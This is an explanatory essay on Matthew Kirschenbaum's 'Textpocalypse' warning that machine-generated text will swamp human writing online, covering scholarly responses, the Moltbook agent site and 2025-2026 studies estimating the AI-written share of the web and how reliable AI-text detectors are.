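# Kirschenbaum's "Textpocalypse": the warning that machine-generated text will swamp human writing

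## What Kirschenbaum argued in 2023 and what he has added since

"Textpocalypse" is a name for a possible future in which machine-written text is the norm online. Matthew Kirschenbaum, then a professor of English and digital studies at the University of Maryland, coined the word in early 2023 and made his case in *Prepare for the Textpocalypse*, an essay that *The Atlantic* published on 8 March, three months after the release of ChatGPT. The essay grew out of a tweet of 12 February and the long exchange that followed, according to Heckman's *Thoughts on the Textpocalypse*. Kirschenbaum had earlier written a history of word processing, and he approached the subject as a historian interested in text as a format that people read and computers store, search and rearrange.

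His argument depends on how large language models are trained. A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To train one, developers collect an enormous quantity of writing, split it into words and fragments of words, and have the program predict each piece in turn. If the program gave the correct piece a probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and large when *p* is near 0. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to make that penalty slightly smaller. After enough rounds, the model can write by repeatedly picking a likely next piece and adding it to the text. Developers refine the model with further training, but the first stage needs so much text that they take a large part of it from the public web. What is on the web therefore affects what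 models learn to imitate. The penalty is calculated the same way whoever wrote the text, so a page generated by another model counts as much as a page written by a person once it is in the collection.

### The argument of the essay

Kirschenbaum starts with plain text. Hobbyists in the 1980s loved text files because they moved easily over slow modem lines, and some people still recommend them because they are easy to share and have a low carbon footprint. The same simplicity makes plain text the easiest digital format to automate, and people have been automating it in some form since the 1950s.

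Kirschenbaum then turns to the financial motive. Websites publish "content", a word whose online sense the columnist William Safire noticed in the late 1990s. Content earns advertising revenue by existing and circulating, whether or not it is true. In early 2023, content farms, which produce cheap articles to attract advertisements, still needed badly paid people to write them. Kirschenbaum asks why anyone would hold back once a program could do that work. He adds a political motive, citing the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who had shown how easily a language model produces a grossly distorted account of the attack on the US Capitol of 6 January 2021.

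Kirschenbaum uses the history of spam to show that none of this was quite new. He takes several older tricks from Finn Brunton's 2013 book on the subject: websites with one set of pages for human readers and another for search engines, emails stitched together from classic novels to slip past filters, and networks of automatic blogs that existed to drive links and traffic. Brunton put the volume of spam at 120 billion messages a day. Kirschenbaum concludes that "the web has already been writing itself for some time", which means that language models speed up a process they didn't start.

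A week before the essay appeared in March 2023, OpenAI released an interface that let other companies build ChatGPT into their own sites and apps. Kirschenbaum saw that someone could now set a model to prompt itself over and over and publish each answer automatically. He compared the outcome to "gray goo", the science-fiction disaster in which tiny self-copying machines smother the planet. He worried that many people would build such systems, for advertising money, ideology or mischief, and that the posts would spread through search results, social media and Wikipedia. Developers would then collect the posts as training data for new models, which would publish still more text.

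He calls the result the "write-write web". The older phrase, "read-write web", described a web whose users both read pages and contributed edits, comments and uploads. In the write-write web, software does the contributing, which can include the hidden text that every page depends on: the code that tells a browser how to lay out the page, the messages that browsers and servers exchange, and the metadata (descriptive labels) attached to images and video. Since models can write code as easily as prose, Kirschenbaum suggests that the web might also end up "rewiring itself". He gives no example of this, and it is the least developed part of the essay.

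For the prose he does have cases, all of them from the nine months or so before he wrote.

In June 2022 someone connected a modified version of GPT-J, a freely available language model, to the anonymous message board 4chan, where it posted 15,000 largely toxic messages in 24 hours, or about one every six seconds. Kirschenbaum presents this as a small-scale version of the runaway scenario, which is a stretch because the bot was posting on a board full of people. The episode shows how much one operator can publish, but little about models prompting one another. The technology site CNET had published dozens of articles written with AI assistance, and at one point a check found errors in more than half of them. Amazon's self-publishing service was receiving books that named ChatGPT as co-author, and such books make money even if they sell only a handful of copies.

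His strongest case is the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*. Its editor released figures showing a steep rise in spam submissions from late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and days later closed submissions to everyone, including human writers. Machine text had become common enough in the magazine's inbox to prompt the closure, though it had not become the norm in published science fiction.

Kirschenbaum also describes a quieter change in what he calls the "mid-range of workaday writing". Microsoft was about to test ChatGPT in its Office programs, and a major research university had admitted using it to draft a campus-wide email about the mass shooting at Michigan State University. He ends with his own working file, whose properties window recorded 941 minutes of editing and some 60 revisions. He fears that this work might not matter, since his words too will become training data, "fossil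 fuel for the coming textpocalypse", though he does not fear that ChatGPT would have done it better.

### Four testable claims

The essay is a warning, and it uses "may" and "could" often. It makes four claims that evidence can support or weaken.

1. Machine text becomes the norm online. Kirschenbaum sets no threshold and does not say what to count. The machine-written share of all pages now on the web, of the pages that went up last month and of the pages that people actually open could be three very different numbers. His own remark that human eyes only ever glimpse "the merest slivers" of spam suggests that they would be.
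2. Nobody can filter it reliably. Here he draws a contrast with ordinary spam, against which the safeguards more or less work.
3. Machine text feeds back into new models as training data. This is the claim he hedges least: his word is "inevitably".
4. Readers stop trusting what they read online. "Don't believe everything you read" turns into "Don't believe anything you read".

Some of these claims could be true without the others. The feedback claim depends on the filtering claim, because a developer with a good filter could keep most machine text out of the training collection. The claim about trust barely depends on the first claim, because readers who merely suspect that a page is machine-written may discount it, whatever the true share of machine text is.

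Kirschenbaum describes the feedback loop but never says that it will make models worse. That idea, which computer scientists call model collapse, has its own experiments and critics. He is concerned about the harm to people, who would be left relying on a store of knowledge "more and more artificial" and estranged from writing as a human activity. His argument would lose very little if models trained on machine text did perfectly well. The outlook for human writers might even be worse, since developers would then need them less.

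### The hard version and the soft version

A month after the essay, the historian Karin Wulf interviewed Kirschenbaum for The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, and asked how readers would know whether a person or a machine had written a text. He replied that within a decade (by 2033) "we won't know and we won't care very much either", though he admitted he meant this to provoke.

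He then distinguished two versions of the textpocalypse. In the hard version, robots flood the web with automatic text. In the soft version, AI becomes part of everyone's daily writing, as spell-checkers, grammar-checkers and predictive text did before it, and most documents become hybrids of human and machine writing. At best, a thinking person cuts and reshapes what the model offers until it becomes part of their own prose. Kirschenbaum expected that the distinction between human-authored and machine-authored documents would, at some level, stop being meaningful.

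The soft version is more plausible, but it complicates the essay's claims. If most writing is hybrid, the machine-written share of the web depends on how much editing by a model makes a person's text count as machine text, and it becomes unclear what a filter should remove. The forecast that nobody will care also conflicts with the claim about trust, because readers who have stopped believing anything online do care where it came from. Kirschenbaum seems to have found both ideas persuasive. In the same interview he predicted that some writers and publishers would market their work as "100% human", like organic food, which would appeal only to readers who care whether a person wrote it.

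He also told Wulf about a danger the essay had left out. Websites already track visitors, and he expected them to start rewriting pages to suit each visitor's profile, so that "the machines also read us". Two people who opened the same address would then find different text.

### Later interviews, and a test case

Kirschenbaum's tone in 2025 was no calmer, but he took care not to sound like an opponent of the technology. "I am not an AI-naysayer," he said in a May interview, the University of Maryland College of Arts and Humanities' *How Matthew Kirschenbaum Sees AI's Impact* (2025). "There will be no Great Unplugging." He now described the textpocalypse as the danger of "surrendering the most powerful way of communicating humanity has devised", and he included the feedback of machine-generated text into training data in the definition. As a sign of the danger, he pointed to a long-running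 project that had used the web to track human language in some forty languages. The researchers had shut it down in late 2024 because they could no longer assume that people had written most of their samples. Their decision indicates how specialists saw the web, but it is the judgement of one project's researchers and does not measure the share of machine-generated text.

If anything, his view on filtering had become firmer. He said he did not believe in detection software, which he thought far too unreliable, especially on work by students who write non-standard English.

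A month later he went further on the first claim. On a technology podcast recorded on 18 June 2025 (TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 824 transcript* (2025)), he described a web on which people write less and less of what we read, and said this "may well be statistically true already", but gave no figure. He mentioned the "dead internet" theory, which holds that most of what people read online is already synthetic and that secretive forces manipulate it, but distanced himself from it by noting that some would call it a conspiracy theory. When the host, Leo Laporte, asked whether telling the difference even mattered, Kirschenbaum, who had forecast in 2023 that people would not care, answered, "I think it matters." He was concerned about the historical record, and worries less about crude fakes than about subtle alterations to texts and images in contested areas such as medieval history. He wants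 libraries, museums and archives to take on authenticating originals.

Kirschenbaum gives his clearest statement of an economic puzzle in the same conversation. Readers face more text than they can handle, while AI developers complain that they are running out of new text to train on. He sees this paradox as central to the textpocalypse. Both can be true if developers lack human writing, which gets harder to pick out as the amount of machine-generated text increases.

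Early in 2026, something close to the hard version appeared on a single website, Moltbook, which the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in late January. It is a discussion site that looks much like Reddit, but its users are meant to be AI agents, which are programs that use language models to take actions such as posting. *Moltbook Is Pure "AI" Hype* (Muldowney, Hanna and Bender, 2026) describes how a person gives an agent access, after which it can post and answer other agents. Soon the agents appeared to be founding a religion. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, called the site "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. But according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, the screenshots he was quoting turned out to be fake.

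*MIT Technology Review* soon raised the main objection, that the agents' activity was "more puppetry than autonomy". In a passage that the security expert Bruce Schneier reprinted in *On Moltbook* (2026), the magazine reported that people had to create and verify the agents' accounts and write the prompts that governed their behaviour. Many of the viral comments came from people posing as bots.

This is a convincing reply to those who saw machines waking up, but it weakens Kirschenbaum's argument much less, because his scenario never needed autonomous machines. It begins with the words "Say someone sets up a system", and the motives he lists are human ones. Moltbook confirms that models can prompt one another in public and keep going, which he could only imagine in March 2023. But it isn't a flood, because the agents wrote on a site built for them, which readers can avoid. Sagit Alkobi Fishman,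 a blogger at *The Times of Israel*, worried that developers may collect the posts for training now that they are on the open web. Developers can exclude Moltbook by its address, but unmarked machine text scattered across ordinary sites is harder to exclude.

Kirschenbaum did not foresee that people would pose as bots, as they did on Moltbook, where human writing contaminated the machine text. Schneier, writing about trust more generally, quoted, mostly with approval, a forecast that AI text will become so easy to make and so hard to detect that ordinary people will conclude they can trust nothing online. The forecast continues, "We're not there yet. But we're close." One reader objected in the comments that machine text cannot get into every site, so people can still choose which sites to believe. That is a fair objection to the claim that people can trust nothing online, as long as the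 chosen sites keep control of what they publish.

### The turn to political economy

Kirschenbaum moved to the University of Virginia in January 2026 as Commonwealth Professor of Artificial Intelligence and English. In April he gave a talk at the University of Pennsylvania, *Textpocalypse Now* (2026). In the abstract, he proposed to examine the political economy of writing (who wants it, what they want it for and who profits) rather than whether AI can write better than people. He starts from the "scriptural economy", a phrase from the French theorist Michel de Certeau. An essay in the journal issue *Writing in the 21st Century* (2026) applies the same phrase to language models. According to its abstract, modern societies had long treated writing as something to trade for value, and language models complete that process, so their factual errors are largely beside the point. Kirschenbaum had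 similarly observed in 2023 that content does its job whether or not it is true.

His attitude to the dead internet had also shifted. He had treated the label warily on the podcast, but in his abstract he used it for an "increasing awareness" that much online reading is "merely eavesdropping on conversations amongst machines". Moltbook had provided a literal example ten weeks earlier, but the claim still needs data to support it as a description of the web at large.

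The book-length version, *Textpocalypse: An Endgame for the Internet*, is due from Bloomsbury Academic in 2027, according to Tech Policy Press' contributor page *Matthew Kirschenbaum*. It will be part of a series on AI and humanity edited by Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor and friend of Kirschenbaum's, who introduced the first three authors in *Announcing 'Intelligence'* (2026). Another of the three, Rumman Chowdhury, said in March 2026 that she thought her book would be the first and that the publisher wanted it out in the first half of 2027 (TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 862 transcript* (2026)). Kirschenbaum is also writing a second book, on the use of AI as a political weapon.

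## How other scholars answered him

Most scholars who answered Kirschenbaum accept that language models will produce an enormous amount of text, but disagree about the consequences. The first replies appeared within four months in *electronic book review*, an online journal about digital writing. Davin Heckman thought Kirschenbaum had understated the danger, and Søren Bro Pold answered Heckman that much of it had already happened.

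### Heckman's darker version

Heckman, a scholar of digital media, set out three collapses in *Thoughts on the Textpocalypse* in May 2023.

Heckman expects language to lose its value much as a currency does, and he pictures people leaving libraries with wheelbarrows of words worth less than the paper they are printed on. Money lets strangers trade as long as they trust the system, but pervasive exploitation destroys that trust and can make the system fail. Words online have also acquired an exchange value, which companies measure in page ranks and engagement and turn into profit. If machines can produce convincing but hollow words without limit, Heckman expects online content to rely increasingly on crude triggers such as sex, fear and despair, until the boom ends in a bust.

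Heckman draws on the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler to explain the loss of cultural skill. On Stiegler's account, nobody is a finished individual, and people become who they are by taking part in a culture, partly through memories that others have stored in books, recordings and archives. A teenager who learns songs from old records, plays them badly with friends and eventually writes one has taken part in this way, and has left something for the next person to learn from. Automated systems bypass this process. They record what someone clicks on, predict what that person wants and deliver it, with nobody else involved. Heckman compares it to ordering food at a kiosk, where the customer punches in the order, swipes a card and waits for a bag without eye contact or small talk. Stiegler calls the result "proletarianization", because people lose the knowledge of how to live, much as factory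 workers lost their crafts to machines. Heckman concedes that radio, film and television had already displaced much folk culture. But those media could only transmit, whereas today's systems also track the audience and now write the material.

The last collapse Heckman describes is that of shared knowledge. He thinks a wise person knows how little they know and is curious about what other people know. Universities, villages, families and churches all depend on that curiosity. A machine that answers at once removes the reason to ask anyone, and Heckman expects that people who have watched online communities fail will welcome it. His essay is the fullest account in the early exchange of what one might call epistemic erosion, the weakening of people's ability to find, trust and share reliable knowledge.

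Heckman also tries to explain why so few of his colleagues talk this way. After the Second World War, American researchers in the tradition of Paul Lazarsfeld concluded that broadcasting mostly reinforced the values people already held. The media industries willingly funded this work, and later scholars kept its sober tone. Critics of new media also risk looking old or allied with right-wing populists. As a result, enthusiasts can speculate freely, while sceptics have to show that harm has already occurred. Heckman wants scholars to be "free to think about what could possibly go wrong" without that burden of proof.

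Heckman is right that the burden is lopsided, but being allowed to speculate doesn't make his speculation likely. He dated his "great semiotic crash", half in jest, to 2024, and it didn't happen that year. Kirschenbaum's defenders can add that the original essay claims less and is easier to check, since an editor can count the spam in an inbox but nobody can measure the knowledge of how to live. Much of what Heckman describes also doesn't require machine text. A feed that recommends only human writing could short-circuit culture just as well, so evidence that Heckman is right about culture would not show that Kirschenbaum is right about text.

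### It has already happened

Pold, a Danish media scholar, replied in July 2023 with *Textpocalypse Now?* Kirschenbaum used the same title, without the question mark, for a talk three years later. Pold argues that technology has shaped text since print at the latest, and that his own profession had too much to read long before ChatGPT. Over the previous 20 to 30 years, insecurely employed academics under pressure to publish had written far more than anybody could read. Universities coped by using measures such as the h-index, which is 20 for a scholar with 20 papers that have at least 20 citations each. A committee can compare these scores without reading the papers. The American engineer Vannevar Bush had complained of the same excess in 1945, and the technology he helped to imagine only made it worse.

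Pold also doubts Stiegler, on whom Heckman relies. Stiegler had criticised the philosophers Horkheimer and Adorno for condemning the culture industry without seeing how far it had formed their own thinking, and Pold suspects him of the same mistake about social media. Heckman likens language to Tolkien's shire, a familiar place to dwell, which Pold calls a paradise myth. The speed of the change worries Pold, but he would rather ask the practical question of how people learn to read machine-generated text. Readers decide whether to trust a text from its references, the way it addresses them and the intention they sense behind it, and a model can simulate all of these almost perfectly. Pold looks for help in electronic literature, which takes the computer as its medium.

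That September, Heckman (2023) conceded the first point outright in *Davin Heckman's Re-Riposte* and called it painful. He described overworked teachers scanning for footnotes to put in documents that few people will read, and admitted that he already needed AI to help him spot fake student papers. But he objected to the word "reactionary". He argued that few people would apply it to wind power, cycling or organic farming, and that wanting to delay or rewind a technical change was no more reactionary. He thought better reading would not be enough, and wanted to rein in the industry and give up surveillance. He drew on Hannah Arendt's idea of freedom as the capacity to do and say what nobody predicted, which he thought a machine built on probabilities ruled out.

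The history supports Pold's view. Jill Lepore's account in *The New Yorker*, recommended by Longreads (2026), goes back more than 70 years, and by the early 1960s there was enough machine writing to cause "both a panic and understandable excitement". The earliest experiment was Christopher Strachey's program for composing love letters. According to *On Artificial and Post-artificial Texts* (Bajohr, 2024), the first in German came in 1959, when Theo Lutz, a student in Stuttgart, had a mainframe computer randomly combine words from Kafka's *The Castle*. One result was "NOT EVERY CASTLE IS OLD". In 2017 the AI researcher Janelle Shane trained a neural network to write recipes, including one for Artichoke Gelatin Dogs.

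Some writing teachers have taken comfort from this kind of continuity. Trainor, in *AI is Manna for Writing Studies*, uses Kirschenbaum's word, which she spells "textapocalypse", for her colleagues' feeling that there is too much to read about AI and that their work is under threat. She prefers "manna", which means both "what is it?" and a gift, because AI has revived questions her field has studied for decades. "We've been here before," she concludes. The Refuse AI movement among American writing teachers is less calm. It holds that models homogenise language and erase minority varieties of English, and that teachers may refuse the technology on principle. Antonio Byrd shares this diagnosis, but he wants students to publish work for the next models to collect, so that the models learn from voices that earlier collections neglected. Kirschenbaum had feared that his own words would be used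 to train the next model. Byrd's answer is hopeful, though a few classrooms will add very little to a collection the size of the web.

Kirschenbaum can agree with nearly all of the history, since he tells the part about spam himself. His argument rests on effort and scale. Lutz needed a mainframe to fill a corner of a magazine, and even Pold's overproductive academics have to spend time on each paper. By 2022 the fantasy novelist Jennifer Lepp was finishing a book every 49 days with an AI assistant, and Bajohr sees no reason why that could not fall to 49 minutes. Deni Ellis Béchard's *The Slop Cycle*, in Scientific American, takes the longest view of the history, from Gutenberg's press to Grub Street, the London quarter where poor writers turned out whatever sold. Béchard still grants that AI raises the stakes, because such text is now almost free to produce but takes up other people's attention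 and leaves them in doubt.

Pold's best example also weakens his argument. If academics responded to too much text by counting papers instead of reading them, the earlier flood of text did damage, and a larger one could do more.

Ordinary readers seem to hold both views at once. *Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance* draws on 2024 interviews with 45 news users in Mexico, the US and the UK, who saw AI both as continuing an old trend towards easier deception and as a break with the past. But they attributed the break to lifelike sound and video, so their view gives weaker support to Kirschenbaum's warning, which is about text.

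### Readers will adapt

Hannes Bajohr, a literary scholar at Berkeley, argues that until recently, readers who met a text they knew nothing about assumed that a human wrote it and wanted to say something. Lutz showed how strong this assumption was. In December 1960 a German youth magazine printed a Christmas poem that his program had generated, signed "electronus", with no explanation. One reader complained about modern poets, and another was glad to see something modern. A third did not understand the poem but felt there was something behind it. Only one recognised that a computer had written it.

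Bajohr expects doubt to replace that assumption as machines take over routine writing that nobody reads closely, such as marketing copy. People already engage in a mild pretence when they talk to a voice assistant as if it had an inner life, though they know it has none. Writing tools make the pretence harder to keep up. The journalist John Seabrook was about to tell his son in an email that he was "pleased" when Gmail suggested "proud of you" instead, and he had the uncomfortable sense that the machine was more thoughtful than he was. The doubt is more serious with a lawyer's letter or a love letter, because readers normally assume that writers mean what they write.

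Bajohr says that doubt about who or what wrote a text cannot last, because people need to reduce uncertainty to a level they can bear. Watermarks, certificates and disclosure laws are attempts to do that, but people can get round them, and he sees good reasons to think that reliable detection is impossible in principle. Readers who can neither resolve the doubt nor live with it may stop asking where a text came from and attend only to what it says, as they do with a street sign. He calls this kind of reading "post-artificial" and expects it to spread to blog posts, brochures and entire newspaper articles, and then to formulaic fiction. It should take longer to reach memoir, whose readers want a real person behind the text, and writing too strange for a model to predict. He admits that all this is highly speculative.

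Kirschenbaum reached the same conclusion in 2023, when he forecast that within a decade people would neither know nor care whether a person had written what they read. Bajohr explains the steps leading to this outcome but doesn't date it, and he takes the idea of a flood of machine-generated text from Kirschenbaum's essay. A defender of the essay could therefore accept Bajohr's whole sequence and still call the result a loss. Readers who have stopped asking whether a person is speaking to them are estranged from writing in the sense Kirschenbaum feared, and by 2025 he was insisting that the difference between human and machine writing matters.

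I think the step from doubt to indifference is weaker than the rest of the argument, because readers can use more than the words themselves to settle a doubt.

Readers can look at who published or sent a text. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, by Campante, Durante and colleagues, found that raising readers' concern about misinformation made them trust news less but visit a trusted newspaper more. Readers also needn't treat every text alike. A patient may care a great deal who wrote a diagnosis without minding who wrote the hospital's parking notice.

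Béchard expects people to adapt in the opposite direction. He argues that after earlier floods of cheap print and film, original work stood out more and audiences wanted more of it. That is encouraging, but histories of this kind include Defoe and Swift because their work survived, and they can't show how much good writing was lost unnoticed.

### More text need not mean more reading

The most direct challenge comes from social scientists who study misinformation. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that a larger supply of false stories matters only if such stories are scarce or people want more of them than they can find, and that neither is true. Misinformation is already plentiful and rarely behind a paywall, yet the average internet user consumes very little, and a small, very active group consumes most of it. People in that group look for different content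 than others do, often because they distrust institutions or are strongly partisan. People's attention is also limited, so most additional text will go unseen. Better-written falsehoods would not change much either, because misleading content is so rare in most people's reading that AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable content to tip the balance.

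Two of the three, Simon and Altay, returned to the subject after the 2024 elections. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), they report that the predicted large effects of AI did not appear, and they directly address the flooding argument. They argue that most people get their news from a few sources they trust, and that those sources would ruin themselves if rivals caught them using AI to mislead. They say flooding would be a worry if people were very unsure whom to trust and had little control over what they saw. Their evidence comes mainly from democracies, and in the 2023 paper, which relied mostly on rich democracies, the three scholars allowed that the effects might be worse elsewhere. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly concludes that AI will probably reinforce existing habits and that lasting changes of opinion will remain hard to produce at scale.

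This is strong evidence against mass deception, but mass deception is only a small part of what Kirschenbaum predicted. Most of the text he predicted is filler that nobody needs to believe. Di Salvo makes a related complaint in *Made for the feed*, that public debate treats the problem as fakery that fools people. The condition about unmet demand may even hold for filler. Columbia IGP's *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) raises the possibility that low-quality AI content reflects a mismatch between what audiences want and what human creators supply.

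Text can also do harm without finding an audience. *Clarkesworld* closed submissions because of a flood of machine-written stories, which hardly any of its readers saw because the editor had to deal with them first. Limited attention protects readers who can scroll past such text, but it makes a flood harder on editors, teachers and moderators, who have to deal with whatever comes in. Pages that nobody opens can also end up in the data used to train language models.

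### What would settle the disagreements

Kirschenbaum and Pold agree about the past but differ over whether text that is easier to produce changes anything fundamental. Submission records from magazines, journals and courts would help settle this. If submissions had risen steadily for years and continued at the same rate after 2022, Pold would be right. A lasting jump, with editors closing submissions or no longer reading them, would favour Kirschenbaum. *Clarkesworld* fits the second pattern, but it is only one magazine.

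The dispute with Simon and Altay depends on whether people read more machine text as more of it goes online. They are right about readers if machine text makes up a growing share of new pages but remains a small share of what people read, and the remaining harm is then to gatekeepers and training data. If both shares rise together, especially in search results and feeds that readers do not control, that meets Simon and Altay's own conditions for concern.

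Bajohr predicts that a label naming a machine as the author will matter less and less to readers, first for routine prose and much later for memoir. Researchers could test this by giving people the same texts with and without such a label, and repeating the study over several years. If the preference for human writing held steady or grew for ordinary news and advice, that would refute him. A strong preference today would not, because he expects a period of doubt.

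Heckman's claim is the hardest to test. Researchers would have to follow people who rely on machine answers, and similar people who don't, for several years to see whether the first group became worse at finding and judging information on their own and stopped asking one another. Surveys showing that trust has fallen wouldn't be enough, because trust falls for many reasons.

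## How much of the web is machine-written, and how it affects readers

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that in August 2026, 23.6% of pages on the open web contained text that a language model had generated or revised.

The pages come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that scans the public web about once a month. The researchers analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 scans going back to January 2019, each with at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words). They scored the pages with two AI detectors. The main one, Open Pangram, is a model trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. The other, Binoculars, measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, and the researchers used it only on pages containing English.

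Detectors miss some machine text and raise false alarms on some human text, so the share of pages they flag isn't the true share. Suppose a detector catches a fraction *s* of machine pages and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of human ones. If the true share of machine pages is *p*, the detector flags *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f* of all pages, which gives

*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

The detector Open Pangram caught 72% of the fully machine-generated texts in a standard English test set. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of English pages archived before 2022, when the web held almost no machine-generated text. At those error rates, if it flags 20% of pages, the estimated true share is about 23%. Visokay and colleagues use a more detailed version of this calculation, in which they estimate error rates for different languages, page lengths and kinds of site. They put the share between 22.9% and 24.4%,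 a range that accounts for their uncertainty about those rates.

The share of pages containing machine text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. If the recent rate held, half of all pages would contain it by about the end of 2029.

### Pages that exist and pages that people read

Machine text could become the norm among web pages, as Kirschenbaum claims it will, without becoming the norm in what people read. To see where the machine text is, Visokay and colleagues sorted websites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that is high when many other high-scoring sites link to a site. The score is roughly the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend on the site.

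Machine text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central tier, which holds about 900 sites, such as WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the Financial Times. In the least central tier, which covers nine-tenths of all sites, the share was 27.5%. The two lowest tiers, which include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, accounted for 79% of the increase in machine text since December 2021. About 6% of pages at government and university addresses contained machine text, compared with 29.5% at .com addresses.

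Over the whole period, the central sites held only 4% of pages but 30% of the total PageRank. By a rough calculation from the published figures, weighting each tier by its PageRank instead of its page count puts the machine-written share between 15% and 21%. The random surfer would therefore meet less machine text than a page count implies, but still a good deal of it.

Readers often find articles through a search engine. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* covers the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. A detector classed 14% of the articles as mostly AI-generated, but only 7% of those ranked first. It classed 18% of the articles cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity the same way. The detector wrongly flags about 4% of human articles, and correcting for this with the formula above lowers the Google figures to roughly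 10% overall and 3% in first place. Graphite is a marketing agency that works on search traffic, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, and its data are well over a year old.

This gives some support to Simon and Altay's view that a larger supply need not mean more reading. News also looks fairly well protected. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025 that found signs of AI use in about 9%, mostly in small local papers. But their own study leaves out most social media, apps, pages behind logins and standalone short posts, and Graphite's covers only articles, so neither measured the feeds where people do much of their reading.

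### Why the published figures differ

Other recent estimates run from 10% to 50%. The Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of English pages in July 2026. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026) estimates that AI writes half of newly published English articles. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English websites that had just entered the Internet Archive and found machine text on about 35% of them by mid-2025.

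| Study | What it covers | What counts as machine text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, any language, August 2026 | Generated or edited | 23.6% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | Generated or edited | 32.8% |
| Pew Research Center | All English pages, July 2026 | Generated or substantially edited | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | Generated or substantially edited | 35% |
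| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | Generated or assisted | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Mostly generated or assisted | 49.9% |

Much of the spread comes from the age of the pages. The Pew researchers' detector flags about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them presumably false alarms, and 35% of dated pages from after it. If *n* is the share of newer pages and 10% of all pages are flagged, then 0.35*n* + 0.01(1 − *n*) = 0.10, which gives *n* ≈ 0.26. On these numbers, about three-quarters of the English web is older than ChatGPT, so machine-written pages would still be a minority even if every newer page were machine-written. This calculation assumes that dated pages resemble undated ones, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and the Pew Research Center warns that they are not a random subset.

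Graphite narrows the sample further by including only articles and lists with a publication date and a tag that identifies them as articles to search engines. Sites that seek search traffic have the most reason to add such tags and to publish cheap machine text, so the 50% probably overstates the share among new pages in general. Dolezal and colleagues took one page per site, so a huge content farm counts no more than a small site. Their 35% matches Pew's partly by coincidence, since it describes sites that were new in 2025, while Pew's figure covers more than three years of pages.

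The hardest gap to explain is between the Pew Research Center's estimate of 10% and another team's 32.8%. Both describe English pages in Common Crawl, a month apart, and rely on Open Pangram, a detector that scores each page from 0 to 1. Pew counted pages that scored at least 0.2. The other team's threshold was looser in practice, judging by its higher rate of false alarms on old pages, though their model then corrects for those. Pew did not correct for missed machine text, but allowing for Open Pangram's 72% catch rate raises its figure only to about 13%.

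The choice of pages also affects the estimate. Visokay and colleagues excluded the roughly 42% of Common Crawl's captures that yielded too little text, and they found machine text about half as often on short pages as on long ones. They calculate that without this selection the same detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages. Pew's 10% is below that range, although they say the range brackets it, so part of the gap remains unexplained.

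Their narrow interval also depends on a large assumption in the main model, that the detectors' error rates changed at most once. After 2021, a rise in flags could mean more machine text or more false alarms, and the data alone cannot separate the two. In a pilot that let the false-alarm rate change from scan to scan, the latest estimate fell to between 9% and 22%. Binoculars was of little use for checking Open Pangram's results, since it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in recent scans. Still, false alarms probably don't explain the whole rise, because the Pew Research Center ran 62,370 pages through a more accurate commercial detector and found a similar upward trend.

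Graphite's estimate of the machine-written share of new articles, by contrast, has stayed at around 50% for five quarters, which Graphite attributes to the poor performance of such articles in search. If half of all new pages were machine-written every year, the share among all pages would rise towards 50% by less each year, but Visokay and colleagues found bigger increases. Machine text may have levelled off in articles while still spreading to shop pages and small-business sites, or owners may be using models to rewrite old pages.

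Kirschenbaum's claim about volume therefore narrowly holds for new English articles. It is false for the web as a whole on all these estimates, though the machine-written share is rising.

### How good the detectors are

All of these figures depend on detectors, which Kirschenbaum said in 2025 he did not believe in. Detectors are now good at identifying long English texts written entirely by a model. Graphite tested three commercial detectors on 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT and 6,000 that it generated with recent models. Each detector wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the human articles and missed, on average, fewer than 2% of the machine ones. Visokay and colleagues tested Pangram 4, a newer commercial detector, on 20,100 pages from before 2022, and it flagged 2 of them.

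Results are worse elsewhere:

- **Short texts.** On passages of one to ten words, Dolezal and colleagues found that Binoculars caught 62% of machine text and wrongly flagged 35% of human text. Their preferred detector, an earlier commercial version of Pangram, made no errors above 50 words, but they tested only 20 machine and 20 human texts at each length.
- **Other languages.** Open Pangram caught only 36% of machine text in languages other than English, and Pangram 4 about 71%. Open Pangram also wrongly flagged 28.5% of old pages that mixed English with another language.
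- **Mixed authorship.** On texts that people had written together with a model, Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%. Neither result is simply wrong, because the two detectors respond to different things.

Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) notes that mixed authorship is partly a problem of definition. Kirschenbaum's soft version of the textpocalypse raises the same problem for any single percentage given for how much of the web is machine-written.

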